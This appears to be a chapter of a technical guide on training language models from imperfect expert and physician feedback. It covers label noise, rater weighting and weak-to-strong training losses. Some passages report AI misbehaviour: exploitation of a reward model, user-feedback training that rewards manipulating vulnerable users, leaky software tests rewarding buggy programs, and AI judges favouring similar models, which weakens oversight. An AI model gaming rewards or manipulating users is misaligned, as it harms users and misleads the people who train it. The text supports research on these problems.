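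They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they truncated the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the model still didn't exploit the reward. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little about the stories, but perhaps not all of the original result. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, retrain on the task-specific reward or rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

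The numbers in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does. Chandna and colleagues still think the risk is real, and point out that it has already occurred with feedback from a product's users, as distinct from paid annotators. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on users' approval rewards manipulation of the users most vulnerable to it. Physicians paid to rate answers have less personal stake in being told what they want to hear.

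The original experiment was flawed because its reward model wasn't given the story and could judge only how good an argument sounded. Developers will meet a similar problem with experts. A physician who has never read the apixaban label, and doesn't look it up, is in much the same position when the model cites it. In the repaired experiment, the model raised its score by being right. A model that is already right 90% of the time has less room to do that, and raters won't recognise some of its gains in accuracy, so more of any further rise in its score would have to come from sounding better.

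### Why studies of wrong rewards disagree

When a stored answer replaces the rater, persuasion no longer helps, because the model is rewarded only for matching that answer. Researchers have tested the effect of making some stored answers wrong, and at first sight their results contradict each other. Zhu and Kang (see the first section) call wrong stored answers destructive. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states the opposite view in its title, and cites earlier work in which Alibaba's Qwen models improved at mathematics even with incorrect rewards.

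Some of those earlier labels were correct. Zhu and Kang took a set from a well-known study that was supposed to contain only incorrect answers, checked 20 of them by hand, and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and sometimes the software failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the set. The earlier study reported that training on the set gave accuracy within 5% of that from training on clean labels. With the correct answers removed, the gap on the same test was 9%.

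Whether a team reports success or damage also depends on its comparison, because similar runs can beat the starting model and still do worse than training on clean labels. At moderate error rates, the two kinds of report differ little. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and found that most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well with 30% wrong labels as with none. Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong.

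The result at 30% is encouraging because the wrong labels were "active" ones, which the model already tended to produce. The correct labels probably made up for them, as they can for random errors. Correct labels would help much less if most of the wrong ones concerned a few kinds of dosing question.

Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Meta's Llama models fitted wrong answers in mathematics almost as fast as right ones, which *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* takes as a sign that they were memorising answers. In general, the models that reached high training rewards fastest on clean data were the least robust to wrong labels.

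This makes the training reward an unreliable way to detect bad labels. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones, because the wrong labels came from another copy of the same model and matched mistakes it already tended to make. Anyone who compared the runs by reward would have chosen the one with wrong labels. The same could happen with physicians' labels if the model has learned physicians' common errors from its training text.

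Most of these studies used artificial errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which preregistered its analysis, instead used the errors that occur naturally when software tests accept faulty programs. On average, training did not make wrongly accepted programs more common, which is what theory predicts when $J$ is above zero. But a developer who looked only at this average would have missed that close to half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify without running anything.

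### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known case in which a model lost medical accuracy after training on human feedback is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Microsoft researchers had access to GPT-4-base, an unreleased version that had learned only to predict text. The public version had also gone through post-training, which included reinforcement learning on human preferences. Google's paper on Med-PaLM 2 lists both versions for comparison:

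| Test | Questions | GPT-4-base | GPT-4 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 86.1% | 81.4% | −4.7 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 80.4% | 75.2% | −5.2 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 73.7% | 72.4% | −1.3 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 88.7% | 86.4% | −2.3 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 97.0% | 92.0% | −5.0 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 85.2% | 80.0% | −5.2 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.0 |
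| College biology | 144 | 97.2% | 95.1% | −2.1 |
| College medicine | 173 | 80.9% | 76.9% | −4.0 |

The base model did better on eight tests and tied on the ninth. Several of the tests are small, so the five-point difference in medical genetics is only five questions. But the difference on MedQA is about 60 questions, too many to attribute to chance. Singhal and colleagues note the drop but don't try to explain it.

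One would expect this pattern if human feedback had damaged a model that knew more than its raters. GPT-4-base already scored well above the pass mark on the US medical licensing exam, and few of the people who rate chatbot answers could have matched that score. If the raters preferred confident or cautious answers to correct ones, post-training could have made the model somewhat less accurate.

But post-training changed several things at once. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), the original source of the scores, says post-training was meant to make the model follow instructions and to reduce biased, toxic and dangerous output. It doesn't describe any physicians correcting the model's medical answers, and nobody has published how often the raters were wrong about medicine. Even if every rating is correct, a model can also lose accuracy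 because training makes it more cautious or focuses on other things.

Some of the lost accuracy seems to depend on the prompt. On sample questions for the first part of the licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 4.2 points below the base model when the prompt contained only the question. With five solved examples in the prompt, the two models scored the same. On MedQA, the examples only narrowed the gap from 5.6 points to 4.7. If post-training had replaced correct medical knowledge with raters' mistakes, five unrelated examples should not have restored it. The examples may have helped the model with the multiple-choice format, which is closer to text prediction than to chat. Nori and colleagues also had to adapt the prompts slightly for the chat version, so the comparison is not exact.

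The results of OpenAI's own tests were more mixed. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average score over a range of exams was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after post-training. The score on a set of questions that physicians use to test their own knowledge fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, in line with the other medical results. In mathematics, the SAT score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%, but the score on the quantitative part of the GRE rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. Raters' mistaken beliefs about mathematics would hardly lower one score and raise the other, so something else must have caused at least some of these changes.

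To find out whether rater error caused the five-point drop on MedQA, OpenAI would have had to train the same base model twice, once on the raters' original preferences and once on a corrected version, with everything else unchanged. If the second model had scored higher, the difference would have measured how much the raters' mistakes lowered the score. If both models had lost the same five points, some other part of post-training would have been the cause, and hiring better raters would not have helped.

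## Collecting expert judgements and weighing them

When a physician rejects 5 mg of apixaban for an 82-year-old man, the rejection alone doesn't show whether the physician made a slip, applied a mistaken rule or made a judgement about this particular patient. Asking the physician at the time takes much less effort than working out the reason later from thousands of recorded decisions.

### What to ask for besides a verdict

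A form with five extra questions might come back like this:

| Question on the form | Physician's entry |
|---|---|
| Which claim is wrong? | "5 mg twice daily" |
| Why? | "He is over 80" |
| What is your source? | None, from memory |
| How sure are you? | 90% |
| Is your objection about fact, safety or style? | Fact |

The physician's reason reveals the mistake because it names only one characteristic, while the label requires two. Anyone with the label can check this in a minute. If the same reason appears on fifty other corrections, the developer has found a systematic error that would have stayed hidden without the reasons. Naming the disputed claim also lets the developer avoid training the model away from the rest of the answer, which may contain sound advice about missed doses and bleeding.

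The last question separates objections that ordinary preference data mix together. A physician who is unreliable on doses can still judge well whether a frightened patient would understand the answer. Safety objections are also worth reviewing separately, because a physician may be right that an answer lacks a warning even if the diagnosis is correct, as in Google's simulated consultation with a woman who had vomited blood.

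Asking experts how confident they are is useful if their confidence tracks their accuracy. Suppose the physician who is right 80% of the time answers 100 questions. She is sure of 40 answers, and 38 of those are right. Of the other 60, 42 are right. If the model is right 90% of the time in both groups, a developer who uses the physician's answer only when she is sure gets 38 + 54 = 92 questions right. Without the confidence ratings, her answers couldn't have improved on the model's. This example is optimistic, because questions that physicians find easy are probably easy for the model too. Physicians can also be confident when they are wrong. One who firmly believes that age alone is enough for the lower dose will still report 90% confidence. The developer should therefore check how often physicians are right at each level of stated confidence, and use that figure instead.

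In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) had 36 physician trainees answer exam-style questions about patients, then mark each sentence of the case as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. This more detailed task took a little over three minutes per question. Most of the language models they tested became more accurate when the case was cut down to the sentences marked highly relevant. The trainees had answered correctly only 2,918 times out of 6,224, so people who often get the answer wrong may still know a good deal about what matters in a case.

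That reading needs some caution because the team kept only the marks that came with a correct answer. This filtering requires an answer key, and the sentences selected by someone who answered correctly may hint at the answer. The team also used the marks to shorten the questions rather than to train a model. The trainees took about as long when they were wrong (3.30 minutes on average) as when they were right (3.26), so a developer can't find the bad answers by looking for hasty ones.

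### Who should judge which case

In the review of diagnostic studies by Takita and colleagues, specialists did much better against the models than other physicians did, which supports having cardiologists judge heart cases. But a specialist's title is weaker evidence than a test on the task itself. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared three retina specialists with three general ophthalmologists. Both groups graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can lead to loss of sight, on a five-step scale (none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative).

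All six graded the photographs independently. The specialists then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus, which served as the reference standard. The table gives the share of moderate or worse cases that each grader found:

| Graders | Each grader alone | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74.4%, 74.6%, 82.1% | 88.1% |
| General ophthalmologists | 74.9%, 75.2%, 76.4% | 83.8% |

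Two of the three retina specialists found no more disease than the ophthalmologists, even though the standard was the specialists' own consensus, which should have favoured them. A developer who paid extra for retina specialists on this task would have gained something from the third specialist and from the majority vote, but little from either of the other two alone.

If a physician sees another physician's answer or the model's answer before forming an opinion, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the answer is right. Answering from scratch takes longer than reviewing a draft, so a developer may want independent answers on only a sample of the cases, large enough to estimate how reliable each expert is.

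It also helps to slip in some cases that the same expert has already judged. In the retinopathy data described in *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), two physicians gave a photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. A physician who graded the same photograph again later repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. A good part of the disagreement between physicians therefore comes from random error.

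### What discussion adds to a vote

According to the specialists' consensus, 210 of the 1,813 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote of the same three specialists had missed 25 of these, classifying 22 as completely healthy. It had also classified 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy. This suggests that experts can find a lot that each of them overlooked when they review the images again together.

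A specialist also reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In 20%, the disagreement was over whether a mark was an artefact, and in 16% it was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate. A missed microaneurysm may be a random error, but dust on a camera lens leaves a similar mark on successive photographs, so it produces a systematic error.

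Discussion also revealed that some specialists were using a different rule from the protocol's. When judging swelling at the centre of the retina, they counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), while the protocol allowed only those within one. In a vote, this would have looked like ordinary disagreement. After discussing it, the specialists could apply one rule to all the photographs.

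In Krause and colleagues' procedure, the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, a weakness that matters more as models improve. If all three had missed the same haemorrhage, the reference standard would have listed the photograph as healthy, and a model that found the haemorrhage would have been marked wrong. A developer with a strong model should therefore also send the panel the cases where the experts all agree but the model doesn't, without saying which answer is the model's. The panel also needs reference material, because three physicians who share the mistaken belief that age alone justifies the lower dose will agree on the wrong answer.

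Full discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, but even a small amount can help a lot. The team had consensus grades for 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the number of training photographs. They trained the model on the ordinary grades and used the consensus grades to choose settings such as the image resolution. Raising the resolution seemed to improve detection of any disease only slightly when they scored the model against the specialists' majority vote. Against the consensus, the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one, rose from 0.952 to 0.984, so a developer with only majority votes might have dismissed a real improvement.

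The finished model was much better than its predecessor at detecting moderate or worse disease, scoring 0.986 compared with 0.942. But it was also trained on more photographs and had a newer design, so we can't tell from the study how much the consensus grades contributed. The team also didn't test training directly on such grades.

### Weighting the answers

Most feedback will never go before a panel, so the developer has to combine conflicting answers by calculation. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If an expert is right with probability $p$, and experts err independently, the expert's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$. It is often easier to add logarithms, which gives each expert the weight

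$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An expert who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The weight is 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%.

Suppose physician A, who is right 90% of the time, says yes, while B (70%) and C (60%) say no. The odds of yes are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 2.57,$$

which is a probability of 0.72. The weighted answer is yes, although the majority says no. This depends on knowing A's accuracy fairly well. If A is really right only 75% of the time, the probability of yes falls to 0.46 and the majority wins.

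### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Surprisingly, a developer can estimate these accuracies without knowing any of the right answers, provided that the experts err independently. Over many questions, A and B will agree 66% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 54%. Two experts with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree at a rate $g$ that satisfies

$$2g - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

The three agreement rates give 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08 for the left-hand side. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2a-1)^2 = 0.64$, so A is right 90% of the time, or 10% if we allow for an expert who is usually wrong. A's estimated accuracy is the highest because the other two experts each agree with A more often than with each other. Two experts would give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three experts.

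Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the general problem for medical records, with any number of categories. They gave each rater a table of error rates. Write $\theta_{j,k,l}$ for the chance that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$, and $\pi_k$ for the share of cases whose true answer is $k$. The calculation goes as follows:

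1. Give each case a provisional answer, for example the majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional answers as true, and work out each rater's error rates and the share of each category.
3. Use these figures to recalculate how probable each answer is for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities in place of definite answers, until the numbers settle.

If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s answer on case $i$, step 3 uses Bayes' theorem:

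$$P(\text{truth}_i = k) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}.$$

A simplified version of the method estimates one accuracy for each of the physicians A, B and C. Judged against the majority vote, A appears to be right 85% of the time, B 81% and C 73%. When A disagrees with the other two, these figures give A a 33% chance of being right. The next round raises this to 42%, because A's estimated lead over the others has grown. The chance passes 50% on the sixth round and approaches the correct 72% after many more, which seems to fit Dawid and Skene's description of the procedure as "slow but sure".

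*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applies a modern version of the method to the data from the 1979 paper, in which five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery. The method assigned 40 of the 45 patients to a grade with almost no uncertainty. One of the remaining patients had a 60% chance of belonging in the second of the four grades and a 40% chance of belonging in the first.

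The original procedure often estimates error rates of exactly zero. A physician who happened to make no mistakes on twenty cases would then have infinite weight and could outvote any number of colleagues. Pullin and colleagues prevent this by starting with a weak assumption about every rater, equivalent to about eight imaginary earlier ratings, 60% of them correct.

The table of error rates is more useful than a single accuracy figure because experts often err in one direction. In another of Pullin and colleagues' examples, five dentists looked for cavities on X-rays. Four were very good at recognising healthy teeth and worse at finding cavities, and the fifth showed the opposite pattern. Krause and colleagues' specialists were like the four dentists. One found 74.6% of the moderate or worse cases but correctly cleared 99.1% of the rest. A "yes" from this specialist multiplies the odds of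 disease by about 80, while a "no" divides them by only about four.

### Learning from each physician separately

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the ratings, but the features of a case can also help determine which expert is right. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning from Crowds*, train a classifier on the cases while they estimate the experts' reliability. The classifier's prediction for each case replaces the overall share $\pi_k$. If two radiologists disagree about a shadow, its resemblance to others that the group mostly called malignant now counts as evidence of malignancy. In their experiments, this worked better than majority voting. But the classifier learns from the same experts, so if they share a mistake, it will learn the mistake and then appear to confirm it.

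Guan and colleagues went further and predicted how each physician would grade a photograph. They had 126,522 retinal photographs with grades from 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees, each of whom had seen only some of the photographs. Their single neural network had 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 physicians who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others. In training, a photograph affected only the outputs of the physicians who had graded it.

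The team then froze the network and learned one weight per physician, without needing an answer key. For each photograph, they combined the predicted opinions of the physicians who had not graded it and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the average grade from those who had. A physician whose mistakes differ from everyone else's tends to get a higher weight than an equally accurate colleague whose mistakes others share, because the first physician's opinion adds more to the combination.

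They tested the results on 3,547 photographs with consensus grades from retina specialists whose opinions they had kept out of the training data:

| Training method | Wrong grades |
|---|---|
| Predict the physicians' average opinion | 23.83% |
| The same, with labels estimated by a relative of Dawid and Skene's method | 23.74% |
| Predict each physician, then take a plain average | 21.86% |
| Predict each physician, then take a weighted average | 20.58% |

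Estimating better labels before training hardly helped. Most of the gain came from modeling each physician separately during training, and about two fifths came from the weights. Letting the weights vary with the image brought no further improvement, though the team thought it might help if the physicians varied more in ability. The obvious equivalent for a language model would be a reward model that predicts each physician's preference separately, which would let the developer change the weights after collecting the data.

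The same team also measured how much a wrong label costs when the error is random. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones. With correct labels it misread 1.01% of the test digits. With half the labels wrong, it misread 2.29%, and with 80% wrong, 8.23%. They found that the information in the labels predicted the results quite well. For yes-or-no questions with both answers equally common, an expert with accuracy $p$ supplies this fraction of the information in a correct label:

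$$1 + \frac{p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)}{\ln 2}.$$

A label from an expert who is 80% accurate is worth about 0.28 of a label that is certain to be correct, so one certain label is worth about 3.6 of the expert's. If a panel's label costs ten times as much as a single expert's, buying single-expert labels is better value. This applies only when the experts' errors are random.

### The model as one more rater

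The developer can weigh the starting model's answer as evidence in the same way. A model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, so the developer should use its answer over that of one 80% expert, whose weight is 1.39. If two such experts agree on a different answer, their combined weight is 2.77, and the developer should use theirs. The same applies if three experts all disagree with the model. If only two of the three disagree with it, the third expert's weight cancels one of theirs, which leaves 1.39 against the model's 2.20, so the model's answer stands.

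With two independent experts, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They split on the remaining 32%, where the developer uses the model's answer. The accuracy is

$$0.64 + 0.32 \times 0.90 = 92.8\%.$$

Three experts are unanimously right on 51.2% of questions and split on 48%, which gives

$$0.512 + 0.48 \times 0.90 = 94.4\%.$$

Two or three experts who are each less accurate than the model can still correct it. Two experts jointly contradict the model on only 10 questions in 100, and they are right on 6.4 of those. Any accuracy above 90% depends on these questions, so it makes sense to pay for a panel on them.

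A single accuracy figure is too crude for the model as well. Krause and colleagues set their retinopathy model to miss as little disease as possible. It detected 97.1% of the moderate or worse cases and correctly cleared 92.3% of the rest. A negative result from the model therefore divides the odds of disease by about 32, which makes it far stronger evidence than a specialist's negative. A positive result multiplies the odds by only about 13, compared with about 80 for a specialist's positive. If their errors are independent, a positive from either one outweighs a negative from the other. But only 12% of the photographs showed this much disease, so a photograph on which the two disagree has just a 25–30% chance of showing it, which is still high enough to justify another look.

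Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* describes a tool that uses a trained classifier alongside people's labels. Cleanlab, which makes the tool, claims it is more accurate than majority voting or Dawid and Skene's method. A model that has already trained on these experts' labels isn't an independent rater alongside them, so the developer should use answers saved from the starting model.

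### When the experts err together

Now suppose the three experts learned the same things and always make the same mistakes. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they always agree, so the developer follows them on every question. Accuracy falls to 80%, ten points below what the model would have achieved alone, because the developer has counted one opinion three times. A developer who knew that the three always agree would give them the weight of one expert, keep the model's answers and stay at 90%.

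Real experts will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that on some share of the questions they all hold one common opinion, which is right 80% of the time, and on the rest they err independently. The same rule for yielding then gives these results:

| Questions with one common opinion | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.8% | 94.4% |
| 20% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| 40% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
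| 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Following two experts does more harm than good once they have a common opinion on more than about 22% of questions. With three experts, the limit is about 31%. Each expert is right 80% of the time throughout, so the whole loss comes from mistakes they share. This makes shared error the main danger in combining experts.

The experts' rate of agreement doesn't show how often they rely on a shared opinion. Three experts who are unanimous on two thirds of the questions could each be right 87% of the time and err independently. They could equally well each be right 80% of the time, share an opinion on about 31% of questions, and judge the rest independently. In the first case, a developer should follow them when they all contradict the model, but in the second, doing so gains nothing.

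Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse. Suppose it is given answers from the 90% accurate model and from two 80% accurate physicians who always agree with each other. The model agrees with each physician on 74% of questions. With these agreement rates, the equation from earlier gives an accuracy of 100% for the physicians and 74% for the model. The most accurate rater gets the lowest estimate, and a developer who trusted these estimates would train the model on all of the physicians' mistakes.

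The surest way to deal with errors that experts share is to measure the overlap on questions with known answers. Suppose two physicians are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the second will be wrong on about a fifth of the questions that the first gets wrong. If the second is wrong on closer to four fifths of them, the two should count as little more than one expert. Recruiting from different hospitals, countries and generations of training probably also helps, since habits such as giving everyone over 80 a lower dose may be local. But physicians everywhere read many of the same textbooks, so the developer should still measure the overlap.

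### Choosing teachers by what the model will learn

If overlap between experts reduces what they can add, overlap between the experts and the model should too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two very accurate models agree most of the time whatever their mistakes are, so the researchers needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because accuracy does. They started from kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and applied it to whether two models are right or wrong on the same questions. For the model with 90% accuracy and the expert with 80%, the similarity is 0 if both are wrong on 2 questions in 100, 0.23 if both are wrong on 5, and 0.62 if the expert is wrong wherever the model is. The researchers' own version also accounts for the probability a model assigns to each answer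 and whether two models choose the same wrong answer.

They then trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, with 12 pairs of teacher and student and 15 sets of questions. Students gained more on the tasks where they were less similar to their teachers. This fits the calculation from the section on weak teachers, where $u$ was the share of useful corrections that the model adopts and $v$ the share of mistakes. If the model and the expert are both wrong on $c$ questions in 100, the accuracy after training is

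$$90 + (10 - c)\,u - (20 - c)\,v.$$

Reducing the overlap by one question adds $u - v$ points, so a less similar expert is a better teacher if the model adopts corrections more readily than mistakes. Otherwise, the extra disagreements do more harm than good.

The team also found that capable models' mistakes have become more alike, and that a model acting as a judge favours answers from models similar to itself. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. A model asked to decide which physicians to trust might similarly favour those who share its mistakes and so have the least to teach it.

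Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that a teacher's accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing in the first place. They divide a teacher's error into a part $L$ that the student can learn and a part $U$ that it can't. In their main case, with average squared errors,

$$\text{teacher's error} = L + U, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + L,$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. Two teachers can have the same total error and very different values of $L$. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other.

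One physician might be right 75% of the time, with scattered errors, while another is right 85% of the time but gives everyone over 80 the lower dose. Selecting by test score would favor the second, yet the model may learn almost none of the first physician's errors and all of the second's dosing rule. The second could still be the better teacher on everything except doses for patients over 80, which is another reason to choose experts separately for each type of question.

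Li and Cai also prove that no number of unlabelled cases can settle the choice of weights. Disagreements between the teachers show how their errors differ but don't reveal any error they share. The paper gives an example with two teachers who each give the same answers in two possible worlds. In one world, the best student comes from giving the first teacher five eighths of the weight and the second three eighths, and in the other the best weights are reversed. Nobody could tell which world they were in without some correct labels.

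A modest number of correct labels may be enough. Five groups of experts have at most four independent differences between them to measure, and the number of labels needed depends on those differences and on the noise in the labels, regardless of how large the student's internal representation is.

The proofs cover students that learn a weighted sum of fixed features, such as a model in which training adjusts only the last layer. For these students, training on a mixture of teachers gives the same result as training one student per teacher and mixing the students. This isn't exactly true when a developer trains a whole language model. But since regular mistakes are easier to learn than scattered ones, the distinction between $L$ and $U$ should still be a useful guide, at least when training is short. To compare groups of experts, a developer can run the small-batch test from the section on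 weak teachers once for each group.

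## Discounting doubtful labels during training

A developer can give an expert's label less weight when it contradicts an answer the model gives with high confidence. The developer can compare the labels with the starting model's answers before training, or build the comparison into the training itself. This takes none of the experts' time, and it works if the model's confidence is a good indicator of whether the model or the expert is right.

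Suppose the model that is right 90% of the time is sure of its answer on 80 questions out of 100 and gets 78 of those right. It is unsure on the other 20 and gets 12 right. The 80% physician does equally well on both groups. Their 26 disagreements then divide like this:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sure** | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| **Model unsure** | 6.4 | 2.4 |

Following the physician only where the model is unsure gives 90 + 6.4 − 2.4 = 94%. The rule avoids most of the physician's mistakes and keeps most of the useful corrections. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the same questions tend to be hard for both the model and the physician.

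The rule also discards the 1.6 corrections in the top row. These are few, but the model's high confidence gives no one a reason to look for the errors they fix. The errors might involve a rare disease that the physician has seen but that barely appears in the model's training data, or a guideline that changed after the model was trained.

### Training on a blend of two answers

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues changed the loss so that the student learned partly from its teacher and partly from itself. They call this the auxiliary confidence loss:

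$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f).$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability for an answer, $f_w$ is the teacher's label, and $\hat f$ is the student's prediction rounded to yes or no. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. Using the formula is equivalent to training on a single blended label, $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat f$.

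For the 82-year-old man in the first section, the model gives 95% to the correct dose of 5 mg, and the physician's label gives it 0. With $\alpha = 0.75$, which the team used for its largest students, the blended label for 5 mg is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Training therefore moves the model's probability for 5 mg from 95% towards 75%, so the model still answers 5 mg, whereas ordinary training would move that probability towards 0.

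Rounding can make the model more confident in an answer even when the only new evidence is a physician who disagrees. If the model gives 5 mg only 60%, its prediction still rounds to 5 mg and the blended label is still 0.75, so training pushes the model's confidence up from 60% toward 75%. Once $\alpha$ is above 0.5, no single label can change the model's answer to the question it labels, however sure the physician is. Labels have more influence at the start, because the team raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training. Labels on other questions can also change the answer indirectly, through what the model learns from them.

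Burns and colleagues chose the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half the predictions in each batch were rounded to yes, which suited their tasks because both answers were about equally common. But if 2 patients in 100 have a disease, the same cut-off would round the predictions for at least 48 healthy patients to "diseased". They recommend setting the cut-off from the teacher's labels in such cases, and they report that similar losses worked poorly when one answer was much more common. Balancing is also practical only when there are few possible answers, so it doesn't carry over directly to written advice.

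With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the new loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, and a few agreed with the truth more often than with their training labels. The model that starts at 90%, has 80% teachers and could reach 95% would have an accuracy of 92% if it recovered 80% of the gap, but less than 84% if it recovered 25%.

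That was the most favourable setting. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, and when teacher and student were close in ability, it helped little or did harm on some tasks. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. A model that is 90% accurate, learning from physicians who are 80% accurate, may be more like the close pairs than like GPT-4 learning from a GPT-2-level model.

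In chess and reward modelling, other methods worked best. For reward modelling, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without using the raters' preferences. This increased the recovered share of the gap by 10–20 percentage points. A developer could do the same with physicians' comparisons, and mistaken preferences couldn't affect the model at that stage.

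### Dropping labels, stopping early and staying close

A simpler approach is to drop labels with a high loss. When the model gives the physician's answer of 2.5 mg a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3. A cutoff of 2 would remove this label, along with any other to which the model gives a probability below about 13.5%. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes gentler versions, including one that reduces the weight of doubtful labels and one whose loss gives extreme outliers no influence.

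These filters usually use the loss after some training, because networks tend to learn widespread patterns first and fit the exceptions later. A label that still has a high loss is therefore more likely to be a slip. But a systematic error is also a widespread pattern. If most physicians in the data give everyone over 80 the low dose, the model learns that rule and the loss on those labels falls, so the filter keeps them and may even drop the few labels with the right dose.

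Burns and colleagues instead kept only the 5–20% of labels that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70–80%, so it may make little difference for labels from physicians who are right 80% of the time.

Early stopping also relies on the model learning most of the useful patterns before the mistakes. The developer saves the model at intervals, tests each version on questions with verified answers, and keeps the best one. With 500 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the developer would notice a fall of five points but could easily miss a fall of one. The timing matters less with the confidence loss. Students stopped at the best moment then recovered only about 5 points more of the gap than students whose stopping point was chosen using the weak labels, while the difference was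 much larger with ordinary training. Either way, stopping early probably loses many rare corrections, because a model is unlikely to learn quickly about a disease that appears in three examples out of 10,000.

The third option is a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. This restrains corrections and mistakes alike, but it restrains weak preferences more. In the first section, 58% of raters preferred the wrong dose, which the model gave 10% of the time before training. Compare that with a question on which the model gives the right answer only 5% of the time and 80% of raters prefer it. The same formula for the optimum gives:

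| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Wrong answer, preferred by 58% | Right answer, preferred by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 74% | over 99% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 84% |
| 1 | 13% | 17% |

With the middle setting, the model still learns the correction but avoids much of the mistake. This works here because the raters agree more strongly when they are right. If 80% of them shared the mistaken belief about apixaban, the model would learn the mistake as readily as the correction.

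Burns and colleagues also tried to limit how much training changed the network, for example with stronger weight decay, which discourages large weights, and with LoRA, which allows only a small, simple change to each layer. They found no clear benefit, but they noted that such limits could matter more when a model can easily fit the labels, as it may when the labels contain human mistakes.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

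Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, don't try to identify the wrong labels. They adjust the training for the number of wrong labels they expect. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score measures how much more probable training has made it:

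$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into $p$, the probability of the marked preference, and the loss is $-\log p$.

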